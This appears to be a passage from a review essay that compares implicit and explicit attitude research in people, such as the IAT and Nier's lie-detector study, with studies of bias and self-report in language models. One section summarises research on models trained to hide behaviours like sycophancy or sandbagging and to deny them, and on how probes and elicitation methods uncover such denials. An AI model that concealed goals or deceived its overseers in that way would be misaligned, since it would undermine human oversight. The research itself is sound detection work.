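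Among the questions about self-presentation, only those about other people's reactions had an independent effect. That suggests concealment more than the sincere correction that Carla makes. But these questions are explicit measures too, so people who hide their prejudice may also hide that they are doing so. That would make editing look less important than it is.

Individual topics show how much disagreement there is when people have little to hide:

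| Topic | Concern about self-presentation (1 to 9) | Correlation of IAT and self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Coke or Pepsi | 2.2 | .54 |
| Microsoft or Apple | 2.5 | .33 |
| Tea or coffee | 2.6 | .38 |
| Pro-choice or pro-life | 4.1 | .70 |
| Thin or fat people | 4.8 | .10 |
| Jews or Muslims | 4.9 | .46 |
| European or African Americans | 5.0 | .33 |

The measures agreed no better about Microsoft and Apple than about race, although people reported half as much concern. Random error doesn't explain the weak agreement, because even a generous correction, which treats the IAT's reliability as .68, raises the correlation for tea and coffee only to about .46. The weak agreement also doesn't seem to come from the IAT mainly measuring views that are common in the culture. Nosek asked people how the average person felt, and their estimates had no relation to their IAT scores after he controlled for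 their own ratings.

In *A Multi-measure Investigation of the Divergence of Implicit and Explicit Consumer Evaluations*, Summerville, Hsieh and Harrington (2010) chose a detergent, a fabric softener and a cold medicine because few people feel pressure to misreport their opinion of them. They used two indirect tests, evaluative priming and a task in which people press keys to move a brand name towards or away from their own name. Neither test predicted how much the 97 participants said they liked a brand or whether they intended to buy it. But the two tests correlated at only .20 with each other, so they may have been too noisy to predict much. The participants also worked for the company that made the products, though in other divisions, and may have had some reason to rate them favourably.

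### A supposed lie detector

Nier (2005), in *How Dissociated Are Implicit and Explicit Racial Attitudes?*, tried to remove people's reason to edit their answers. In the laboratory, 112 White students took a race IAT and the Modern Racism Scale. They had also completed the scale some weeks earlier. Nier told one group that the IAT was the closest thing psychologists had to a lie detector, and showed them a television report that supported this claim. A second group heard that the test had turned out to be unrelated to racial attitudes, and the rest heard nothing about it.

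| What the students heard about the IAT | Racism score weeks earlier (1 to 7) | Racism score in the laboratory | Correlation of IAT and racism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a lie detector | 2.30 | 3.55 | .51 |
| Unrelated to attitudes | 2.13 | 2.96 | .18 |
| Nothing | 2.02 | 1.82 | .14 |

Students who thought the test could expose them admitted to more prejudice. If they had all raised their scores by the same amount, the correlation would not have changed, so those with more negative IAT scores must have tended to raise theirs more. The correlation was about as high (.53) among those who answered the questionnaire before taking the IAT, so they weren't just copying their performance on it.

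Nier estimated that the correlation in the lie-detector group would be .79 without random error. The same correction raises the correlation among students who heard nothing from .14 to about .21. If both figures are right, editing explains nearly three-quarters of the gap between .21 and a perfect correlation. But the lie-detector group had only 41 students, so the true value of its uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .24 to .71.

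It is also unclear whether the students were reporting their own opinions, because Nier asked those in the lie-detector group to give the answers that the computer would predict. Carla could correctly predict that a computer would find her automatic reaction of –2 and still sincerely think well of the group. Students who were told that the test was unrelated to attitudes got the same instruction and showed little agreement, but they had no reason to consult their feelings when guessing its output. So the experiment shows that people can report more about their automatic reactions than they usually do, but not that their usual answers are insincere.

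For race, editing probably explains a substantial part of the gap. Payne and colleagues' experiment supports this, because matched tests agreed much less when students tried to avoid bias. But editing can't explain weak correlations in general, since they also occur for attitudes toward computers and hot drinks.

### A probe and a rating on one scale

Researchers can look for editing more directly in a language model, because they can read its activations as it answers. Wu and Shi did this with the story of the doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. Gemma 4 12B gave the doctor low ratings for malice. This could mean that it represents little malice in the doctor, or that it represents more than it reports, perhaps because post-training taught it not to accuse whistleblowers.

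To compare a probe with a rating, Wu and Shi had to put them on a common scale. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differed only in the motive they gave the actor: duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm. They treated duty and intent to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest. Texts that state a motive mark 1 on its scale, and texts that state its opposite mark 0:

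position = (reading – average for opposite texts) / (average for texts stating the motive – average for opposite texts)

Suppose the model's average rating of duty is 5.5 for texts that state it and 3.0 for texts that state an intent to harm. A rating of 4.5 for the doctor then becomes (4.5 − 3.0)/(5.5 − 3.0) = 0.6. The probe's reading is rescaled the same way, using the probe's own averages. If the model suppresses a motive, its rescaled rating should be lower than the probe's rescaled reading.

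They ran 200 simulated respondents through each version of the story. A simulated respondent is the same model with a short description of the person it should answer as. The table gives the rating minus the probe reading, with 95% intervals:

| Motive | Doctor tells the clinic | Doctor tells the authorities | Doctor tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) | +0.64 (0.42 to 0.84) |
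| Concern for others | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) | +0.23 (0.08 to 0.53) |
| Self-interest | –0.05 (–0.21 to 0.13) | –0.03 (–0.20 to 0.15) | +0.29 (0.09 to 0.51) |
| Intent to harm | –0.12 (–0.12 to 0.06) | –0.15 (–0.15 to 0.06) | –0.07 (–0.15 to 0.19) |

Wu and Shi preregistered that they would judge by the versions in which the doctor tells the clinic or the authorities. In those versions, the ratings of self-interest and intent to harm did not differ reliably from the probe readings, so the low ratings don't look like suppression. The estimates for intent to harm are in the direction that suppression would produce, and they are at the very bottom of their intervals, so a small amount of suppression remains possible.

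The ratings of duty and concern for others were higher than the probe readings whenever the doctor reported the fraud. In a version where the doctor kept silent, the rating of duty was 0.37 lower than the probe reading, so the model doesn't always exaggerate duty.

Finding no difference is informative only if the instruments could have detected one. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the doctor a grudge, the probe reading for intent to harm rose by 0.24 (0.11 to 0.41) and the rating by 0.20 (0.19 to 0.22). The self-interest probe is less reliable. It read only 0.57 to 0.68 when the story stated the motive outright, and it barely detected the rivalry over a job. The evidence against suppression is therefore better for intent to harm than for self-interest.

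Gemma's free-text answers also suggest that it isn't editing its reports. In an earlier study, people explained in their own words why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet about them. Depending on the version, 9 to 16% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi gave the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93% of its answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead left the figure at 7% or less. A model that had learned never to accuse whistleblowers would probably have ignored the grudge.

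Wu and Shi conclude that the model exaggerates virtuous motives in its reports. It rated duty even higher for the doctor than for people in texts that state this motive outright, which is hard to see as accurate. But the probes may miss motives that a story only implies, so part of the apparent exaggeration may come from the probes. A sentence about patients at risk raised the model's rating of concern for others by 0.27 but the probe reading by only 0.13.

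The motives also responded differently to steering. Wu and Shi took the difference between the average activations for a motive and for its opposite, and added some fraction of it at the point where the model answers. Before steering, the model rated intent to harm 0.70 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. The rating rose smoothly as they steered towards that motive, and reached the human level at 0.88 of the full difference. The model rated duty 0.37 points higher than people did. Steering away from duty had little effect up to 0.8 of the difference, where the rating was still 0.26 points above the human level, but at the full difference the rating was 0.80 points below it.

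One would expect a smooth rise if nothing blocks the model from reporting an intent to harm. The sudden drop for duty suggests that the rating depends on more than the direction Wu and Shi steered along. But steering didn't isolate single motives. Steering towards intent to harm also brought the self-interest rating close to the human level and raised the rating for concern for others, which was already too high.

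The probe results come from one model with 12 billion parameters. Four Claude models gave broadly similar ratings, but Wu and Shi couldn't read their activations. The prompt also told Gemma to answer as a member of the public, so an inflated rating might be a prediction of what such a person would say. And because the doctor was a character in a story, the model had nothing to gain by hiding its view.

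### Models that learn to deny a goal

Researchers study concealment by giving a model a hidden goal or behaviour and training it to deny having one, so they know the right answer when they question it. Marks and colleagues published an influential study of hidden objectives in 2025, and later work borrowed several of its methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. At first, the models often confessed when asked. The researchers then collected prompts that had produced confessions and trained the models to give unrevealing answers to them. Confessions became much rarer, but the behaviours remained. Training had edited the models' reports, and their denials give no reason to think they had acquired a second goal.

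An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts in ordinary conversation. It did best when another model helped it try many prompts outside the usual exchange of question and answer. Its success rate was 58.0% when the model with the hidden behaviour continued plain text, 53.2% when that model wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the investigator supplied the first words of the model's reply. Marks and colleagues had used the first two methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had most success with the third in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. These results suggest that the denial comes largely from the assistant persona and that the model still has the information it denies.

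Reading or steering activations helped less. It raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made little difference for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. These rates depend on the investigator, which sometimes failed to use good evidence.

A false denial isn't always a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it or say it by reflex. They found limited evidence that earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding, so they trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information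 about the user's gender.

An AI judge that read the reasoning detected these lies best. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classified correctly, was .82. Guessing would score .50. Two kinds of probe scored .52 and .65, although they had scored .85 and .81 on lies induced by a prompt. The comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

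In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did much better on seven of these models and one of their own. They used probes that combined many layers and tokens, and trained them on about 153,000 conversations. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. Given one denial from each, the probe would pick out the lie 99.5% of the time. The median for the eight models was 90.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

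A method that needed no access to activations did equally well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method scored a median of 91.3%. So a model's probabilities can reveal a lie even when its chosen words deny it. Researchers who record only the chosen words will overestimate the gap between what a model represents and what it can report.

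The probe scored only 63% on a model that was meant to underperform at maths and deny it, but 93% when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. The model may not have known about its goal until it saw the example, in which case its earlier denials were sincere.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on examples of unrevealing answers, and also penalised some of them for confessing. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) points out that a tool for describing activations in words helped investigators much more with the models that were not penalised. It suggests that those models are more aware of their behaviour, or at least represent it more strongly. If so, penalising confessions may weaken the internal evidence of the behaviour as well as change the answer.

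### With and without a reason to conceal

A model's failure to report a state doesn't show that the model edits its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, the injected pain state changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could decode it where the answer formed. They could also train a model to name the state without error. Without that training, the state produced almost no more reports than control conditions did. The models may not have learned to connect the state with the words for it.

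*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar gap for preferences. Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose according to the randomly generated preferences of 100 characters. An early version chose well but often misreported the preferences. With further training, its choices improved only modestly, to .92, but the faithfulness of its reports rose sharply, to .83, although nobody had trained it to report. The training didn't reward concealment, so the early reports must have been wrong for some other reason.

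A better test compares the internal reading with the report in two conditions, only one of which gives the model a reason to conceal its goal. Suppose researchers tell a model in one prompt that its developers will retrain any model with the goal of avoiding shutdown, and in another that the developers will leave such models unchanged. The researchers read a probe for that goal at the same token in both conditions, just before the model answers.

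| Explanation | Probe reading | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The model edits its report | Same in both conditions | Denies the goal only when concealment pays |
| The model can't report the goal | Same in both conditions | Fails to mention the goal in either condition |
| The prompts bring out personas with different goals | Differs between conditions | Differs in the same way |

Nier's experiment had a similar design, with the IAT in place of the probe. The students' IAT scores were about the same in all three groups, but their questionnaire answers differed, as we would expect if the students edited those answers.

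Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on models. They first asked multiple-choice questions without any pressure and kept those that a model answered the same way all ten times. Then they added a hint that pointed to a different answer. When one of the larger models followed the hint, their best probes could detect almost perfectly that it was departing from its original answer, which should also happen if models edit their reports before giving them.

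In another experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers as false, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the denials to customers on the free plan. The model denies the goal to both kinds of customer, so the internal reading is needed to detect this difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona on the free plan may not "believe" it has the goal.

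The two prompts should be as alike as possible apart from the reward, because a question alone can change a probe reading. The test also can't distinguish a model that training has made deny the goal out of habit from one that can't report it, since each will deny the goal in both conditions. To tell them apart, researchers could compare copies of the model from before and after it learned to deny the goal. If the probe reading is the same in both but only the earlier copy admits the goal, training has edited the report.

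## Whether quick and considered answers come from different processes

The two-process view is about how people form an answer, which happens before they edit it. If quick answers come from associations and considered answers from judging what is true, different things should affect each. Hearing "he isn't cruel" should strengthen the association between the man and cruelty, because the sentence mentions them together, while the word "isn't" should affect only the considered answer.

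### Logic in automatic evaluations

Psychologists have tested this prediction by teaching people facts about strangers and then measuring their attitudes indirectly. *A Patchier Picture Still* describes an experiment by Gawronski and colleagues based on the idea that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Participants saw photographs of unfamiliar people together with pleasant or unpleasant things. They then saw photographs of other people and learned whether the people in the first set liked or disliked them. A stranger disliked by an unpleasant person has two negative associations, so participants who merely added up associations would have liked that stranger least. On the indirect measure, participants favoured such strangers, as they would if they had reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend.

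Negation is a more direct test. Some philosophers doubt that implicit attitudes are beliefs because they seem insensitive to words such as "not" and "if". *Logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Weinreich and colleagues, 2025) argues for the claim in its title by studying the negation of two kinds of adjective. A bipolar adjective has an everyday opposite, so someone who hears that a man is "not tidy" can remember "messy" and forget the "not". A unipolar adjective such as "adventurous" has no obvious opposite, so the listener has to remember the negation itself. Rejecting an association that one already has is different from learning a negated statement from the start, and may leave the association in place.

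Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) found that automatic evaluations, like deliberate ones, can be shaped by "model-based" learning, in which people use their understanding of how actions lead to outcomes. "Model-free" learning relies on past rewards instead. Suppose someone has often won money by pressing a red button, then hears that pressing it now loses money. A model-free learner still favours the button, while a model-based learner avoids it. Earlier findings suggested that only deliberate evaluations were model-based. In three experiments with 2,572 people, Melnikoff and Kurdi found confounds in that evidence, and after removing them saw model-based learning affect automatic evaluations on two different measures.

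These results count against the idea that automatic evaluations merely record what has occurred together. They are weaker evidence that people reason while they take an indirect test. Participants could work out that an enemy's enemy is a friend while they were learning the facts, and might then only recall that conclusion during the test. A quick answer can therefore depend on earlier reasoning even if people don't reason when they give it. De Houwer's propositional account allows for this, and so does the APE model, in which affirming a new belief changes both measures.

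### Whether people know their automatic evaluations

In 2014, Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict the pattern of their results on IATs about five pairs of social groups. Someone who ranks their five scores correctly has predicted the pattern, even if they underestimate every score. People shouldn't be able to do this if "implicit" means "unconscious", as many assume. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 exact replications, and participants in all of them predicted their patterns accurately. Hahn had run or closely supervised every replication.

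However, Carla might predict her scores without inspecting her reactions. She could reason that a group with a bad reputation will probably get a bad score, or assume that the test will agree with her stated opinions. In *The Explicit Anchor*, Nudler, Morris and Kurdi propose that people start from their explicit evaluation and adjust it using whatever else they know.

Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, tried to prevent such guesswork from helping. In eight experiments with 6,794 people, they introduced unfamiliar targets and shifted participants' implicit and explicit evaluations of them in opposite directions. Participants then predicted their implicit evaluations poorly or no better than by guessing, and often expected them to shift in the wrong direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*,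 reports the strength of the link between predictions and scores as .38 among participants whose two evaluations agreed and .11 among those whose evaluations diverged.

This weakens the argument from Hahn's results, because people's success in predicting their scores for familiar groups may come partly from inference. But it doesn't show that people are unaware of their reactions to those groups. The participants had only just formed their evaluations of the new targets, and people may know a reaction better after years of having it. Even if Carla can predict her IAT scores, her quick and considered answers might still come from different processes.

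### A word-association test for models

A language model presses no keys, so researchers can't time it as they time people. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore turned the IAT into a written task. A prompt gives the model two words that stand for two groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of other words, such as "wedding" and "office". The model has to write one of the two names after each word on the list. The score is

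score = (share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B) – 1

In one example, GPT-4 had to assign seven sciences and seven humanities subjects to "girl" or "boy". It assigned English, humanities, music, arts and literature to "girl", but also biology and chemistry. It assigned the other five sciences to "boy", along with philosophy and history. Five of the seven words for each group fit the stereotype, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 – 1 = 0.43. Assigning words at random would give an average score of about 0. In another test, GPT-4 assigned eight pleasant words to "white" and eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

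Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open Llama family on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on all but two, which involved Asian and Hispanic names. Yet GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on existing tests. For example, when a question about a social group didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

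This looks like the human dissociation, but the two kinds of test also differ in format. The ambiguous questions included the option "not enough info", whereas the word task offers no neutral answer. A model can refuse or divide the words evenly, but none of the models refused, and a model that looks for a sensible rule for sorting "wedding" and "office" between Julia and Ben has little except the stereotype to base it on. The word task also forces a comparison. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked it about one person at a time, and was nearly as favourable to women studying science (91%) as to women studying the humanities (100%).

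A second test, which asks for decisions, also forces a comparison. In one prompt, the model writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the 21 stereotypes, a one-point rise in GPT-4's word-association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, with a plausible range of 2.1 to 3.4. For example, if the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

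However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it could see its word pairs when it made the decision. Bai and colleagues did this so they could match each decision to a score, much as psychologists match two measures from the same person. Kocielnik and colleagues' results on sycophancy show that this kind of agreement can disappear when a model can't see its earlier answers. So some of the link between GPT-4's word pairs and its decisions may come from consistency within a conversation rather than a lasting association.

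Bai and colleagues also compared the word task with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They couldn't access GPT-4's own embeddings, so they used embeddings from two other OpenAI models. Across individual prompts, bias in the embeddings correlated at .36 with GPT-4's word-association score. The correlation was .72 when they averaged the scores for each stereotype. Since averaging reduces random error, the two measures probably have more in common than the lower figure suggests. But the embeddings predicted decisions less well than the word task did.

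Bai and colleagues use "implicit bias" to refer to an indirect way of measuring associations, and don't claim to have found an automatic process. They warn that an indirect measure doesn't show whether anything is conscious or unconscious, in models or in people.

### Counting reasoning tokens

The word task records which pairs a model produces but not how much processing they take. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) sought a closer counterpart to response time by counting the tokens that reasoning models write before they answer.

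Each prompt lists the words for four categories and gives a rule, such as always categorising men as related to career and women as related to family. The model then categorises one name. In Lee and Lai's example, a model uses 64 reasoning tokens to assign "Steve" to career under this rule and 192 to assign him to family under the opposite rule. Both answers follow the instructions, so only the amount of reasoning shows a difference between them.

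They ran ten such tests on five models. All five wrote more for the unexpected pairing when the categories were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, or young and old people. On the three tests about race and three about gender, OpenAI's o3-mini and Qwen-3 8B also consistently wrote more for the counterstereotypical pairing. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b did so on all but one of the race tests. Across the ten tests, o3-mini used an average of 53% more tokens for unexpected pairings.

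Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on all six tests about race and gender, using about 47 to 67 fewer tokens when the rule went against the stereotype. Training had probably made Claude wary of sorting people by stereotype, so it wrote more when the rule required this. If token counts simply measured the strength of associations, Claude would have to associate careers more with women than with men, and pleasant words more with African Americans than with European Americans. Claude's refusals also fit the explanation that it was wary of stereotypes. It refused 21% of all prompts, and 84% of those refusals came under the stereotypical rule. By contrast, o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came under the counterstereotypical rule. Across the models, nearly all refusals were on the race tests.

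The content of Claude's reasoning only partly supports this account. Claude discussed the relevance of bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. It also often identified the task as an IAT. But it mentioned the IAT almost three times as often under the counterstereotypical rule, where it wrote less, so recognising the test doesn't explain the extra tokens. Lee and Lai leave the cause open.

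A deeper problem with treating token counts as evidence of automatic processing is that the IAT puts people under time pressure, whereas Lee and Lai let the models write as much as they needed, a difference they acknowledge. Longer reasoning could mean that a strong association made the task harder, or that the model was checking an odd instruction. They suggest limiting reasoning tokens to imitate time pressure. If a tight limit made models break the rule for counterstereotypical pairings, that would be better evidence that something like an automatic association was competing with the instruction.

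### Turning reasoning on and off

Researchers can also vary the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones gave Bai and colleagues' word task to four families of models with and without reasoning, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs of each. They expected reasoning to reduce bias because of an earlier experiment on artificial grammars, in which a person or model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judges whether new strings fit. Both people and language models do worse at this when they have to put their reasoning into words. If stereotyped word pairs come from the same kind of statistical learning, reasoning should weaken them too.

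| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | .413 | .130 |
| Claude | .589 | .181 |
| Gemini | .519 | .491 |
| Llama | .462 | .461 |

With reasoning, the scores of the GPT and Claude models fell by about 69%, while those of the Gemini and Llama models hardly changed. The comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Apsel and Jones could turn reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so they prompted it to reason step by step. The Gemini result shows that even built-in reasoning doesn't always reduce the score.

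Apsel and Jones then repeated the experiment with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is roughly neutral in meaning but often appears near unpleasant words such as "damage", while "restore" often appears near pleasant ones such as "peace". They took these words from *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022), which found that people rate the words as neutral but show good or bad associations with them in a priming test. The models showed a similar pattern. Their ratings of the two sets of words didn't differ reliably, but without reasoning they tended to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones.

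Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model family. The tendency rose slightly in the GPT and Claude models, but the increase could be due to chance. This is hard to reconcile with a general automatic process that deliberation overrides. Such a process would produce both the association between "cause" and unpleasant words and the one between women and family, so reasoning should weaken both.

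A learned response to sensitive topics explains the pattern better. Developers train models to avoid social stereotypes but have no reason to train them to treat "cause" and "restore" alike. The differences among the 15 stereotypes also support this explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, followed by the one between gender and career, and both are widely known as harmful stereotypes. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words such as "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, so a model may be less likely to treat them as sensitive.

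The evidence from neutral words is limited because it covers only eight target words, and comparing four ratings with four others could easily miss a real difference in how the models rate them. The result could also fit the APE model, because few people have beliefs that conflict with pairing "cause" with "damage". But even on that account, the effect depends on which associations the language model has learned to reject, so reasoning doesn't simply replace associations with considered judgement.

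It is also unclear what the reasoning does. Apsel and Jones suggest that it might bring in egalitarian values from the start, or that the model might first reach a stereotyped answer and then suppress it. Only the second resembles a quick reaction followed by a correction. Researchers could look for a stereotyped answer in the written reasoning, though a model might form one without writing it down.

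### The same attitude in people and in models

Implicit and explicit measures might agree more closely in models than in people if models lack the split between automatic and considered processing. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues gave models and people matched tests of how strongly they associated Straattaal, a way of speaking shared by many young people in Dutch cities, with having a migration background.

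In the human study, 83 people took an IAT in which they sorted words from Straattaal and standard Dutch along with names such as Mohamed and Laura. They also rated each way of speaking on a 100-point scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background". Both measures showed a strong association. The average D score was 0.99, and people placed Straattaal 45 points further towards "with migration background" than standard Dutch. But the two measures correlated at only .19, which was not statistically significant.

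Seven models answered the same rating questions and did a version of Bai and colleagues' word task with 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. The correlation between the two was .58 when the prompt for the word task didn't name the ways of speaking or the groups. When the prompt named them, the correlation was higher, though the paper gives it as .67 where it reports the results and .73 where it compares the models with people. Either value would fit Payne and colleagues' finding that more similar tests agree better, because the rating questions also name the categories.

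The correlations of .19 in people and .58 in models don't show that implicit and explicit attitudes are closer in models. The first was calculated across people, and the second across seven models that were each told to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, as someone who doesn't, or given neither instruction. Telling a model to answer as a user lowered its scores on both tasks, which would by itself make the scores correlate. The models also differed widely in how strongly they made the association, with average word-task scores from .05 for Qwen3-30B to .87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the people made it strongly, which tends to lower a correlation, as with flowers and insects.

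The estimates are also imprecise. With 83 people, a correlation of .19 is compatible with a true value from about –.03 to .39. The correlation of .58 is based on 21 cases, from seven models and three instructions. Even if these cases were independent, it would be compatible with a true value from about .20 to .81.

The topic may matter too. The models openly rated Straattaal as typical of people with a migration background, perhaps because that rating partly describes who speaks it. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, which asked models about their intention to avoid bias, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was strongly negative. Models may give similar answers to direct and indirect questions when nothing in their training discourages the direct answer.

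Oldenhof and colleagues also gave 40 people the word task they had given the models. Each person did four versions, with six Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, people assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. Naming the categories raised the models' scores considerably but did not change people's scores. People had apparently noticed the two categories and applied a rule instead of judging each word separately.

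Oldenhof and colleagues infer this from the answers and did not time people or ask how they had decided. Still, people's answers were as regular as one would expect from a deliberate rule, which supports the paper's suggestion that the task is indirect rather than implicit. The models' answers varied more from word to word, so the task may measure different things in people and in models.

### What "implicit" means for a model

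In people, the way of asking and the process tend to go together, because direct questions usually leave time to think and indirect tests usually don't. In models, researchers can vary the two independently:

| | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Oldenhof and colleagues' ratings | Some earlier experiments on explicit bias |
| Indirect test | Oldenhof and colleagues' word task; Apsel and Jones's task without reasoning | Apsel and Jones's task with reasoning |

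Oldenhof and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning on both tasks, so they compared two immediate answers. Those answers agreed, which suggests that direct and indirect questions can draw on the same learned associations, but this doesn't show whether reasoning would add a different process. Apsel and Jones kept the indirect question but changed the process, and sometimes got a very different answer. They also cite experiments in which reasoning increased bias on some direct questions, so the effect of reasoning may depend on how researchers ask the question.

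To separate the two influences, researchers would need to ask the same models direct and indirect questions about the same topics, and have them answer each both immediately and after reasoning. If the process mattered most, a model's immediate answers to direct and indirect questions should resemble each other more than either resembles the answer after reasoning. If the way of asking mattered most, a model's answers to direct questions should be similar with or without reasoning, and so should its answers to indirect questions. Topics such as "cause" and "restore" would show whether the result depends on training about social stereotypes.

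On the present evidence, "implicit" describes only how researchers question a language model. The word task can reveal an association that direct questions miss, but neither its format nor a stereotyped answer shows that the association is automatic. Claude's answers changed with reasoning, which shows that how a model arrives at an answer can matter. But reasoning would separate automatic from considered processes only if it had similar effects where models haven't learned to avoid a particular answer, and so far it hasn't had them.

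## Whether an older evaluation survives beneath the newer one

According to Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler's two-attitudes view, Anna's quick reaction to the neighbouring group differs from her considered opinion because her childhood evaluation stayed in memory after she formed a new one. To test this, researchers need to know which evaluation came first, but they usually meet people long after their attitudes have formed. One solution is to create the attitudes in the laboratory.

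### Teaching people two attitudes at once

In *Of Two Minds*, Rydell, McConnell and colleagues (2006) introduced people to a stranger called Bob. On each trial, a pleasant or unpleasant word flashed on the screen too briefly to read consciously. Participants then saw Bob's photograph and a sentence about something he might have done, guessed whether the behaviour was typical of him, and learned whether they were right. For some participants, Bob behaved well while the flashed words were unpleasant. After many trials, they rated Bob and took an IAT about him. The researchers then reversed both kinds of information, so Bob now behaved badly and the words were pleasant, and measured the attitudes again.

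People rated Bob according to his behaviour, but their IAT scores followed the flashed words. After the first round, people could say they liked Bob while the IAT showed a negative attitude, and after the second round this pattern was reversed. Rydell and colleagues concluded that explicit attitudes depend on information people can consciously consider, while implicit attitudes build up gradually as a person or thing appears alongside good or bad things.

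This would be strong evidence that people can form two conflicting evaluations of the same person, but weaker evidence that an old evaluation survives beneath a new one. The IAT score changed in the second round, just as the ratings did, so it didn't preserve people's first impression of Bob.

Other researchers haven't been able to reproduce the result. In 2018, Heycke, Haaf and Stahl published two registered replications, for which they committed to a plan before collecting the data. They reworded some of the sentences about Bob because the original sentences had contained some of the flashed words. The implicit measures didn't follow the flashed words in either replication. After the first, they learned that the original study had used a different set of test words, but the second replication had the same result.

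*Of Two Minds: A registered replication* reports two further attempts to reproduce the effect, with 593 people in four countries and three languages. The words appeared for between 13 and 27 milliseconds. The two kinds of measure again did not diverge, and the paper calls the original effect "replicably non-replicable". This suggests that the earlier failure to reproduce it was not due to the exact timing or the language.

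These failures count most directly against the idea that people acquire implicit attitudes from things they don't notice. Heycke explains in a dissertation that theories disagree about whether this is possible. On the propositional view, people have to notice that two things occur together before the pairing can change what they like. Under the APE model, people can learn associations without noticing the pairing, as long as they pay attention to the things themselves. Hofmann and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 253 studies found that awareness of the pairings was the best predictor of whether people's likings changed. Awareness is hard to measure, though, because someone who has forgotten a pairing may guess it correctly from how they now feel about the things.

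Implicit and explicit evaluations can still diverge despite these failures. In Moran and Bar-Anan's experiment with cartoon creatures, the two measures gave different results even though participants could hear the sounds clearly. A word shown for a fiftieth of a second may be too weak to create an association. But supporters of the two-attitudes view have lost what Heycke and colleagues describe as some of the strongest evidence for separate processes.

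A better test of survival would give people one attitude and then try to replace it. Gregg and colleagues did this with invented groups and found that people's automatic preferences were harder to reverse than their stated ones. This would be expected if the first evaluation survived. But the APE model also predicts it when people reject a reaction without forming a favourable association to replace it, so the result doesn't show that they had stored a second evaluation.

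### One factor or two

Psychologists can also study existing attitudes by giving people many measures and checking which scores correlate. Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji did this with their 93 students and concluded that implicit and explicit attitudes were distinct but related. In *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures*, Schimmack reanalysed the correlations and argued that a single attitude was enough to explain them.

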